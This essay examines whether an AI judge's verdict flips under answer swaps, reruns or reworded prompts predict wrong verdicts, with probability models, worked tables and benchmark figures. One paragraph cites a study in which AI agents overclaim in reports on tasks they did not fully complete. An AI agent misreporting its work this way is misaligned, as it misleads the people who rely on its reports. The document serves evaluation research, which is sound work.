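# Does an AI judge's inconsistency on an item predict that its verdict is wrong?

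## What are an inconsistent verdict and a wrong one?

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, in place of a human rater. Developers use AI judges to rank chatbots, to supply the reward when training a new model, and to choose among candidate answers, mostly because they cost less than human raters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that 19,500 verdicts cost under 7 dollars from a cheap commercial model and about 82,000 dollars from human experts.

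AI judges make mistakes, but checking every verdict by hand would defeat the purpose of using one. Inconsistency might be a warning sign that is easy to check. We can give the judge the same case twice, presented slightly differently, and see whether the verdict changes. This works only if the verdicts that change tend to be the wrong ones.

### Verdicts and labels

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two judging formats relevant here. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a user's question and two answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge writes a short explanation, then answers A, B, or C for a tie. In single-answer grading, the prompt contains one answer, and the judge writes an explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10. Two answers can also be compared by their ratings, with the higher-rated answer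 winning. An *item* is one thing to be judged, either a single answer or a question with two answers to compare.

A verdict is wrong if it differs from the item's *label*, the verdict taken as correct. For an open-ended request, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, the label has to come from people. Zheng and colleagues wrote a set of 80 questions of this general sort, called MT-Bench, generated answers with six models, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Where several raters voted on the same item, the majority vote can serve as its label.

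Other questions have answers that a program can check. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to each of a set of hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They kept only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. That left 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct answer, so the label does not depend on anyone's taste. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives little indication of which is correct.

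An *error* is a verdict that differs from the label. Some labels are mistaken, especially human ones, so a few verdicts count as errors only because the label is wrong.

### One item, three tests

Zheng and colleagues show how a judge can go wrong with a question that asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds for x strictly between −15 and 5, which gives the 19 integers from −14 to 4. Assistant A answered 19 without any working. Assistant B worked through the two cases, found the right range, miscounted, and answered 20. GPT-4, the judge, was told to solve the problem independently before comparing the answers, but it reproduced Assistant B's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and picked B. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the question, it answered 19.

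There are three standard ways to test whether a wrong verdict would have changed if someone had asked the judge again. All three leave the content of the item unchanged.

A *swap* reverses the order of the answers, so the answer of 20 now comes first. The verdict is the answer that wins, not its letter. A judge that outputs "B" in both orders has changed its verdict, because B is now the answer of 19.

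To *resample* is to send the identical request again.

A *paraphrase* rewords the instructions but leaves the question and both answers unchanged. For example, "Which assistant's answer is better?" might become "Which response is more accurate?"

A *flip* is a change of verdict under any of these tests. Single-answer grading has no order to reverse, so only resampling and paraphrasing apply, and a change in rating is a flip only if it crosses a threshold. A drop from 7 to 6 is a flip if the pass mark is 7, but not if it is 5.

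*Flip rate* can mean either the share of items on which the verdict flips or the share of repeated runs on one item that give a different verdict. Different tests for inconsistency may also flag different items. *Jagged Judges* (2026) illustrates this with five made-up items. On one of them, the verdict stays the same through ten repeats at temperature zero but flips when the two sides trade places.

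### Why identical requests can get different verdicts

Resampling is useful only because a language model can return different text for the same input. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. The *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the output often still varies between runs, contrary to what many users assume. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

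The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders, in a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, produces sums that differ in the last binary digit. A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions. A hosted service processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, which can change the order of the additions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason hosted models are not repeatable.

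A difference in the last digit usually changes nothing, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two texts diverged from there. An AI judge that explains itself before giving its verdict reaches many such near-ties, and a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different verdict.

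*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between 0.13% and about 10% of a judge's verdicts changed at temperature zero, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0.

Engineers can also remove the rounding variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes running one prompt 50 times at varying batch sizes and getting three or four distinct outputs, then only one after a change to the arithmetic. A judge running on that software would never flip its verdict on an identical request at temperature zero, but it would still miscount integers. A clean record on this test can therefore reflect the serving software as much as the judge, so a stable verdict is hard to interpret without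 knowing which test was used.

### Four kinds of item

Every item either flips or holds under a chosen test, and its verdict is either right or wrong. That makes four groups:

| | Verdict wrong | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict flips** | *a*: error with a warning | *b*: false alarm |
| **Verdict holds** | *c*: stable error | *d*: sound verdict |

If an item has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the judge must choose between them, then a flip means that one verdict was right and the other wrong. To put the item in a column, the analyst has to decide in advance which verdict counts, such as the one from the first run or the majority over several runs. This choice can move items between *a* and *b*.

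Two quantities measure how well flips predict errors. The *flagged share*, *a* / (*a* + *c*), is the share of all errors that fall on items that flip. The other is the contrast between the error rate among flipped items, *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the error rate among stable ones, *c* / (*c* + *d*). A warning sign can do well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose a judge makes 150 errors on 1,000 items, and 200 of the items flip, 90 of them wrong. The error rate is 45% among the flipped items and 7.5% (60 out of 800) among the stable ones, so a flip is a strong warning sign. But the flagged share is only 60%, so someone who rechecked every flipped item and trusted the rest would leave 60 wrong verdicts in place.

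Those 60 are *stable errors*, which are wrong verdicts that do not flip under the test applied. Whether an error is stable therefore depends on the test. GPT-4's verdict on the integer question would be a stable error under a swap if the answer of 20 won in both orders, but it might still flip under a paraphrase.

### Consistent judges and consistent verdicts

The question about items is easy to confuse with the question of whether less consistent judges make more errors, where the evidence looks encouraging. Feng and colleagues measured how often a swap changed the verdicts of each of thirteen models, and compared this with each model's error rate on two labelled benchmarks. Models that changed their verdicts more often also tended to make more errors. The rank correlation (1 would mean an identical ordering) was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial set, where one answer in each pair looks appealing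 but is wrong, and 0.89 on RewardBench2.

This is useful to someone choosing a judge, but it does not show that a judge is more likely to be wrong on the items where it flips, because each judge contributes only one pair of numbers to the calculation. In the LLMBar comparison, the flips and the errors even come from different items.

One judge can flip less and be more accurate than another even if neither judge's flips help identify its wrong verdicts. In a made-up example, two judges each decide 100 items by majority over ten runs, and an item counts as flipped if any run disagrees with the majority. The first judge flips on 10 items and gets 1 of them wrong, along with 9 of the other 90, for an overall error rate of 10%. The second flips on 30 items and gets 9 of them wrong, along with 21 of the other 70, for an overall error rate of 30%. Each judge's error rate is the same on flipped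 items as on stable ones.

Even when whole judges are compared, consistency is only loosely linked to correctness, and the link depends on the test. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent when rerun, but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability they measured, 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, about 19 percentage points away from an even split, and its chance-corrected agreement with the labels on JudgeBench was the third lowest.

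Making a judge more consistent does not automatically make it more accurate. Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judging to GPT-4's prompt. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but agreement with human raters barely changed.

### The MT-Bench rule

Zheng and colleagues swapped the answers to keep their order from deciding which chatbot won, because the judges they tried often favoured whichever answer came first. They gave the judge each comparison twice, once in each order, and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie.

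Under this rule, they compared GPT-4 with their human raters. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 and a human agreed in 85% of the cases where neither had recorded a tie, a result that did a lot to make AI judges respectable. Two humans agreed in 81% of such cases, and random choice would give 50%. With ties included, among them GPT-4's flips, GPT-4 and a human agreed in 66% of cases and two humans in 63%, against 33% for random choice.

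The 85% agreement figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. The others were excluded because either GPT-4's verdict or the human vote was a tie, and every flip by GPT-4 is in that group. GPT-4's remaining verdicts had all stayed the same after a swap, yet 15% of them still went against the human vote. Not all of that disagreement is due to GPT-4, given how often the humans disagreed among themselves. GPT-4 also matched the majority of human votes 85% of the time, while individual raters matched it 90% of the time.

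Recording a tie is a sensible precaution for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show which answer is better. On a question like the one about integers, where one answer is right and the other wrong, a tie is an error. Tan and colleagues drew that conclusion for JudgeBench, where they run each pair in both orders and mark contradictory verdicts as incorrect. This makes the test stricter than the scores suggest. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of random guessing, but a judge that guessed at random separately for each order would get both right only a quarter of the time. Because the scoring counts every flip as an error, a JudgeBench score on its own cannot show whether flips and errors are correlated.

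Neither rule changes a verdict that comes out the same way twice. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and with the ordinary prompt it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 runs. It must therefore have failed in both orders on at least four questions. Swapping the order would not have flagged those failures unless GPT-4 had switched from one wrong answer to another.

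## Why should flipping and error go together?

A simple model shows why flips tend to accompany errors, and why many errors occur without flips. Suppose an item has two possible verdicts, one right and one wrong, and each run of the judge independently gives the right one with probability *p*. A run is then wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Two runs disagree if one is right and the other wrong, in either order, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

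| *p* | One run is wrong | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 18% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

As *p*, the chance that the judge is right on a given run, falls from 1 to 0.5, error and disagreement rise together. Below 0.5, error keeps rising but disagreement falls, and at *p* = 0 the judge is always wrong and never flips. More reruns don't solve this problem, because a 90-to-10 split over a hundred runs looks the same whether the 90 are right or wrong. Treating consistency as a sign of correctness therefore assumes that few items have a *p* below 0.5.

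The model also predicts that a flipped verdict is wrong half the time. When two runs disagree, exactly one is right, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second, whatever the value of *p*. The same should hold when the answers are swapped, if the right answer is equally likely to come first or second. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports results close to this for four judges on JudgeBench. When the swap flipped the verdict, the verdict from the original order matched the label 47–51% of the time. When the verdict held, it matched 60–69% of the time, so it still disagreed with the label on 31–40% of those pairs.

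### Where *p* comes from

We can think of a verdict as the sign of a sum. The judge picks the right answer if

quality gap + bias + noise > 0.

The quality gap is how much better the right answer really is. Bias is whatever else pushes the judge toward that answer, or away from it if negative, by the same amount on every run. Noise is the part that changes from run to run. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal, with spread *s*, then *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap + bias)/*s*)).

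With a gap of 1, a spread of 1 and no bias, *p* is 0.73. A bias of −1 cancels the gap, so *p* falls to 0.5. A bias of −3 lowers *p* to 0.12, so most runs give the same wrong verdict. Halving the spread at that bias lowers *p* further, to 0.02. Lowering a real judge's temperature can have the same effect, so that the error remains but a rerun is less likely to reveal it.

Versions of this sum are standard in statistics. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of paired contests into rankings, makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in strength. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to AI judges by giving the chance that judge *r* prefers model A's answer to model B's as

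σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A,r − λ_B,r).

Here σ is the logistic function used above, θ is each model's ability, γ is the judge's bias toward a position, and λ is the judge's affinity for each model, which may be highest for itself.

A test can expose a part of the sum only by changing that part. Resampling, swapping and paraphrasing each change some parts and leave the others unchanged.

Resampling changes only the noise, and a strong judge may have little of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had not covered all the files in its task. The judge decided whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or claimed the opposite. It gave the same verdict on all eight identical requests in 705 cases (91%). The disagreements clustered in cases on the line between an explicit false claim and a misleading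 report, where we would expect the sum to be close to zero.

Swapping the two answers reverses the position bias, so the verdict flips only when that bias outweighs everything else in the sum. Suppose there is no noise and the judge favours whichever answer comes first by 1.5. If the gap is 1, the sum is 2.5 when the right answer comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so the verdict flips. With a gap of 2, the sums are 3.5 and 0.5, and the verdict holds even though the judge is just as biased.

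Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order can't detect this pull, so Qwen 3 8B could have near-perfect test–retest reliability and still have a strong position bias. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts but only 2.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though Gemini was no more consistent than Qwen when rerun in the same order.

Paraphrasing the prompt can change how the judge weighs one quality of an answer against another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges, with 20 runs for each combination. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 25% of cases. Comparing majorities removes most of the noise between runs, except on items that were already close to an even split.

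### Biases that travel with the answer

These tests may all miss a bias toward long or polished answers. Zheng and colleagues listed the bias toward length, which they called verbosity bias, alongside position bias in 2023. Swapping the answers changes which one position bias favors, but verbosity bias still favors the longer one. In the example with a gap of 1 and a position pull of 1.5, if the right answer is also the shorter one, and this lowers the sums by 3, they become −0.5 and −3.5. The judge is then wrong in both orders, and because its verdict stays the same, the swap doesn't reveal its position bias either.

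This is a realistic worry for some judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one more elaborate than the other. It preferred the elaborate one every time. Obvious filler had the opposite effect, so the bias is toward apparent substance more than length. When judges with this bias had to pick the five best answers from a pool of 30, taking a majority vote over both orders found 61% of them, the same as with no correction.

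Xu and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone cannot separate such a taste from quality. If an answer has quality θ and elaboration *x*, and the judge's taste for elaboration is *c*, the answer's appeal to the judge is θ + *cx*. Adding δ*x* to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from the judge's taste gives (θ + δ*x*) + (*c* − δ)*x*, which still equals θ + *cx*, so the probability of every verdict is unchanged. A judge that overrates elaborate answers therefore has the same verdict probabilities as a fair judge in a world where elaborate answers are better. Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons and learned nothing more about *c*. The effect of position can be separated from quality, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

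One remedy is to write the same content at two lengths and compare the versions, since their quality is equal by design. But this changes the answers, so it is not a rerun, a swap or a paraphrase of the instructions. Penalizing length is risky because longer answers are sometimes better. On a set of summaries rated by people, correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best ones. Not all judges have the problem. Xu and colleagues measured almost no preference for elaboration in GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8, although they tested Opus on only one pool of answers.

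A judge's preference for answers from its own model family also stays with the answer when the order is swapped. Adding more judges may not help if they share a preference. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit a sum like the one above to a panel of judges, with separate terms for the item, each judge's lean toward one of the two answers, the effect of a swap or a new rubric, and noise. They describe the item term as the panel's consensus preference rather than the truth. If every judge on the panel prefers the longer answer, that preference becomes part of the consensus, and the paper's measure of uncertainty can stay low.

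Missing knowledge can make a judge's verdict either flip or repeat. If the judge has no information about which answer is right, its estimate of the gap between them is about zero and noise decides the verdict. The verdict then flips, so inconsistency works as a test for error. If the judge has learned something false, it estimates a gap in the wrong direction and tends to repeat the error. A judge with no information but a bias toward long answers will also repeat its verdict, because no knowledge counteracts the bias.

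A study by Krumdick and colleagues, described in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), found that AI judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions for the study, and experts marked over 1,200 model responses.

### A hundred items

How well flips predict errors depends on how many items have each value of *p*. Take 100 items:

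- 60 with *p* = 1, where the judge is always right
- 20 with *p* = 0.7
- 10 with *p* = 0.5
- 10 with *p* = 0, where a bias or a false belief always wins

We expect 21 errors in one run, with 6 from the items at 0.7, 5 from those at 0.5 and 10 from those at 0. A second run gives the right verdict on 70% of the 6 and half of the 5, so it disagrees with 6.7 of the 21 errors, or 32%. It also disagrees with 6.7 correct verdicts.

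We could keep rerunning and flag any item on which at least one run disagrees with the others. If the first run's verdict is the one that counts, the expected numbers are:

| Total runs | Items flagged | Errors among them | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| No limit | 30 | 11 | 10 |

Rerunning the judge can reveal only 11 of the 21 errors, however many runs we do, and five runs reveal nearly all of those 11.

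With enough runs, majority voting corrects the items at 0.7, is still right about half the time on the items at 0.5, and also keeps those ten errors at 0. The total falls from 21 errors to 15, but on ten of the remaining 15 the judge gives the same wrong verdict in every run.

A flip also predicts error much less well for a majority verdict than for a single verdict, because the majority already takes the flips into account. After unlimited runs, 30 items have flipped at least once, and the majority is wrong on 5 of them (17%). It is wrong on 10 of the 70 unanimous items (14%). If just two of the items at *p* = 1 were at *p* = 0 instead, the unanimous verdicts would be wrong slightly more often than the majority verdicts on items that flipped.

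### When the link is strong, weak or reversed

Two judges can make the same number of errors, but rerunning them could reveal far more of one judge's errors than the other's. The first three judges in this table are each correct 79% of the time.

| Items at *p* = 1 / 0.7 / 0.5 / 0 | Errors in one run | Flagged share after one rerun | Error rate when both runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30 / 0 | 21 | 56% | 12% |
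| 60 / 20 / 10 / 10 | 21 | 32% | 17% |
| 74 / 5 / 3 / 18 | 21 | 9% | 20% |
| 20 / 20 / 10 / 50 | 61 | 11% | 63% |

When the two runs disagree, the error rate is 50% in every row. For the third judge, a flip is still a clear warning, but flips are so rare that rechecking those items would barely reduce the number of errors. For the last judge, a verdict is more likely to be wrong when it repeats than when it flips. With one rerun and two possible verdicts, this happens only if the judge is wrong on more than half of all items. That is unlikely for a decent judge on ordinary items, but possible on items that someone has chosen to mislead it.

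In all four rows, the flagged share after one rerun is the judge's accuracy × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between errors in two runs. ρ is 1 if both runs always fail on the same items, and 0 if failing on an item once doesn't change the chance of failing on it again. In the original example ρ is about 0.60, so the flagged share is 0.79 × 0.40, which gives the 32% found above.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the chance of a correct vote varies, to explain why juries of AI judges fall short of expectations. On LLMBar, it estimates correlations between jurors' votes of 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of MiniMax models. If we treat a second juror as a rerun of the first, disagreement between the two could flag at most about 6% of the first juror's errors for Qwen3 and about a third for MiniMax.

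*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 50 reruns per question. On the median question, only 4–6% of runs went against the majority verdict, and about a third of the questions never flipped. But on 28% of questions, more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority. Verdicts on many questions were therefore consistent or nearly so, even though the researcher had picked pairs of answers that were close in quality. The study had no labels, so it cannot show whether those consistent verdicts were right or wrong.

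Studies of question answering do have labels, and the same arithmetic applies to them, except that with more than two options both runs can be wrong and still disagree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people sampled OpenAI models 50 times per question. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on about three-quarters of its entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was wrong this consistently for every person who tried them, although they had written their own prompts. Ding notes that a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys, but faulty keys are unlikely to account for so many.

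Inconsistency predicts error better for newer models on easier material. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, the odds of error were about eight times as high for inconsistent answers. But 60% of the wrong answers were still highly consistent.

### When disagreement equals error

The overall disagreement rate equals the overall error rate if, for every split, the majority verdict is right as often as its share of the runs. Suppose the runs split 70 to 30 on a set of items, and the majority verdict is right on 70% of them. A run then has probability *p* = 0.7 of being right on 70% of the items and *p* = 0.3 on the other 30%. The expected error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, which is also the chance that two runs disagree. If the condition holds, we can estimate how often the judge is wrong without labels.

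*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) made this argument for neural networks trained separately on the same task, and found that disagreement between just two networks predicted their test error well. The argument depends on a condition called calibration, which for an AI judge would require, among other things, that unanimous verdicts are never wrong. In the example of 100 items, some unanimous verdicts are wrong, and the disagreement rate of 13.4% is well below the error rate of 21%.

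Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when people most want an estimate, and that checking calibration on new data takes labels. I think the second objection is decisive against avoiding labels altogether, because a judge that is always wrong on an item (*p* = 0) is as consistent across reruns as one that is always right (*p* = 1).

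### The same pattern in people

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI judges existed. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Asher Koriat recalls asking people in the 1970s to match pairs of opposites in foreign languages, such as *chou* and *mei*, with their English equivalents, *beautiful* and *ugly*. They were right 58% of the time, somewhat better than chance. Their accuracy was 66% when they were most confident and 54% when they thought they were guessing wildly. The puzzle was how they could tell a good guess from a bad one in a language they had never heard.

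Koriat's explanation is that people can't directly tell whether their answers are correct. They feel more confident in answers they find compelling, and those answers are usually correct. To test this, he needed questions that most people get wrong.

In the 2008 experiment, he gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, and deliberately included many deceptive ones. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. Confidence correlated with correctness at +0.47 on the 35 questions and at −0.24 on the 13, so on those 13 the students were more confident when they were wrong. They were right 23% of the time on the 13 questions, with an average confidence of 69%.

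The students then answered everything again after a short break, which is much like resampling. They repeated right answers more often than wrong ones when the popular answer was right, and did the reverse when it was wrong, although the second difference was smaller and only modestly significant. Some students may have remembered their first answers, which an AI judge can't do if it gets each request afresh.

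*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes a mechanism close to the *p* model. A person facing a question thinks of a small sample of considerations, perhaps seven, and chooses the answer that most of them favour. If 70% of the considerations that might come to mind favour one answer, the person will choose it about 87% of the time. The same is true when that answer is wrong, so sampling makes people more consistent in whichever direction they already lean. Confidence reflects how one-sided the sample was, so it predicts whether the person will give the same answer next time. It predicts correctness only to the extent that the person's considerations tend to favour the right answer.

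Beyond trivia, Koriat (2011) found the same pattern in perceptual judgments, such as which of two irregular lines is longer. It also appeared within individuals who made the same comparisons five times. On comparisons that a person usually got wrong, that person was more confident when giving the wrong answer than when giving the right one.

Koriat thinks the same process makes confidence informative on ordinary questions and misleading on deceptive ones, where the popular answer is wrong. He had to search for deceptive questions, but someone who selects outputs for high scores from an AI judge could collect such items unintentionally.

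## How much of a judge's error does swapping reveal?

Suppose a judge must choose between two answers, the label marks exactly one as right, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. If it picks the same answer both times, it is either right twice or wrong twice. If it flips, it is right once and wrong once.

Call the share of pairs that flip *f*, and the share that the judge gets wrong in both orders *w*. A flipped pair contributes one wrong verdict out of two, and a pair that is wrong both ways contributes two out of two. The judge's error rate, averaged over the two orders, is therefore

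error = *f*/2 + *w*.

The flagged share is the part of this error that falls on flipped pairs:

flagged share = (*f*/2) / (*f*/2 + *w*).

If a judge flips on 10% of pairs and is wrong in both orders on another 10%, its error rate is 15%, and swapping reveals a third of it.

Measuring *f* doesn't require labels, but measuring *w* does. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the general principle that if the correct outputs for several inputs must be related in a known way, and a model's outputs aren't, then at least one output is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Reversing two answers doesn't change which is better, so a judge that flips on 30% of pairs must have an error rate of at least 15%, because one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong.

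### 1,850 pairs in both orders

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to apply this rule to a wide range of judges. Its main subject is JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label but writes no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about 12 dollars for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers gave JEV and the other judges 1,850 pairs of answers, including all 350 JudgeBench pairs. The other 1,500 came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Every judge saw each pair in a random order and then in reverse.

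The language models were instructed to put factual correctness and valid reasoning first, not to favor an answer merely for its length or confident style, and to choose A or B. To match JEV's format, the other language models gave a verdict and their own estimate of each label's probability, with no explanation. Nearly all the reasoning models ran at low effort, so these results may not carry over to a judge that writes out a long analysis before choosing.

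Swapping the order of the answers changed JEV's verdict on 3.7% of the RewardBench pairs. JEV was right in both orders on 90.8% and wrong in both on the remaining 5.5%. On JudgeBench, its verdict changed on 11.1% of the pairs, and it was right in both orders on 74.0% and wrong in both on the remaining 14.9%.

On JudgeBench, JEV was right in both orders on 259 pairs, wrong in both on 52, and flipped on 39. Of its 700 verdicts, 143 (20.4%) were wrong, with 104 on the pairs it got wrong twice and 39 on the flipped pairs. Swapping reveals the 39 errors on flipped pairs, or 27% of the total. On RewardBench, the error rate is 7.3% and swapping reveals 25% of the errors. So swapping reveals about a quarter of JEV's errors on each benchmark, although JEV makes nearly three times as many errors per pair on JudgeBench.

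These figures average over the two orders. They change slightly if someone keeps the verdicts from one order and uses the other only as a check. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors in the original order and 68 in the reverse order, and 52 pairs were wrong in both. The check would therefore flag 23 of 75 errors (31%) in the original-order verdicts and 16 of 68 (24%) in the reverse-order verdicts.

JEV flips so rarely that a consistent verdict is only weak evidence that it is right. Without the 39 JudgeBench pairs on which it flipped, JEV is wrong on 52 of the remaining 311, so its error rate falls only from 20.4% to 16.7%.

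JEV's 27% implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.66 between its errors in the two orders, using the relation given earlier for reruns (flagged share = accuracy × (1 − ρ)). If those errors were uncorrelated, swapping would reveal about 80% of them.

GPT-6 Astra's errors are even more stable. On JudgeBench, it was right in both orders on 325 pairs, wrong in both on 22, and flipped on three. Its error rate was 6.7%, about a third of JEV's, but swapping revealed only 6% of that error. Three flips are too few for a precise estimate, and two more would have raised the figure to about 10%. On RewardBench, where there were 20 flips, swapping revealed 9% of the error.

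### Fifteen language models and two reward models

The next table applies the rule to all seventeen judges that Li and colleagues compared. The judges are in order of their error rate on JudgeBench, except for the last two, which are reward models. Reward models are trained to score or rank answers and do not follow written instructions. Li and colleagues published the flip rates. The error rates and flagged shares for the first sixteen judges are calculated from their figures, using only pairs on which both orders produced a valid verdict.

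| Judge | RewardBench: flips | Error | Flagged share | JudgeBench: flips | Error | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 7.3% | 9% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 6.6% | 17% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 32% | 5.2% | 8.9% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 23% | 6.6% | 10.7% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.3% | 33% | 8.7% | 11.0% | 39% |
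| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 5.9% | 18% | 12.9% | 11.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4.7% | 7.4% | 32% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 7.5% | 29% | 24.6% | 19.4% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.5% | 7.1% | 32% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 56% |
| JEV | 3.7% | 7.3% | 25% | 11.1% | 20.4% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.3% | 9.9% | 42% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.1% | 8.7% | 35% | 24.9% | 25.2% | 49% |
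| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 9.0% | 43% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 13.0% | 32% | 34.7% | 31.9% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 11.1% | 39% | 28.3% | 33.6% | 42% |
| PairRM | 13.2% | 33.9% | 19% | 13.1% | 45.7% | 14% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 28.9% | 0% |

On RewardBench, swapping reveals less than half of every judge's error. On JudgeBench, it reveals more than half for only four of the seventeen.

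The share of a judge's error that swapping reveals depends on more than how often the judge is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and JEV have similar error rates on JudgeBench, 19.4% and 20.4%, but swapping reveals 63% of Gemini's error and only 27% of JEV's. Much of Gemini's error comes from favoring the second answer. On 77 of the 86 pairs where its verdict flipped, it chose whichever answer came second. JEV has no such strong preference, and when it is wrong, it usually picks the same wrong answer in both orders.

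A poor judge can have a high flagged share. A judge that always picked the first answer would flip on every pair, so its flagged share would be 100%, with an error rate of 50%. Li and colleagues tested a small open model, Laya English, that came close to this. It flipped on 79.7% of JudgeBench pairs and was wrong about half the time, and its flagged share was 78%.

### Does the flagged share fall as judges improve?

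Among the fifteen language models in the table, those with fewer errors tend to have a lower flagged share. The rank correlation between error and flagged share is 0.56 on JudgeBench and about 0.7 on RewardBench. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because flips count toward both quantities. All else equal, a judge that flips less will have a lower error rate and a lower flagged share.

The flip rate, *f*, and the rate of being wrong in both orders, *w*, are more informative separately. On RewardBench, *w* hardly differs between judges. For fourteen of the fifteen language models it is between 4.8% and 6.8%, while their flip rates range from 1.3% to 8.7%. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, was wrong in both orders on 6.6% of pairs, compared with 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Its error rate is lower only because it flips about a sixth as often. Some of the errors counted in *w* may come from mislabeled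 pairs, on which even a perfect judge would appear wrong.

On JudgeBench, both kinds of error fell between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but flips fell more, from 92 to 3, while pairs wrong in both orders fell from 54 to 22. The OpenAI models in between follow the same pattern. The flagged share falls with each release in the table, from 46% for GPT-4.1, through 31%, 29% and 23%, to 6% for GPT-6 Astra.

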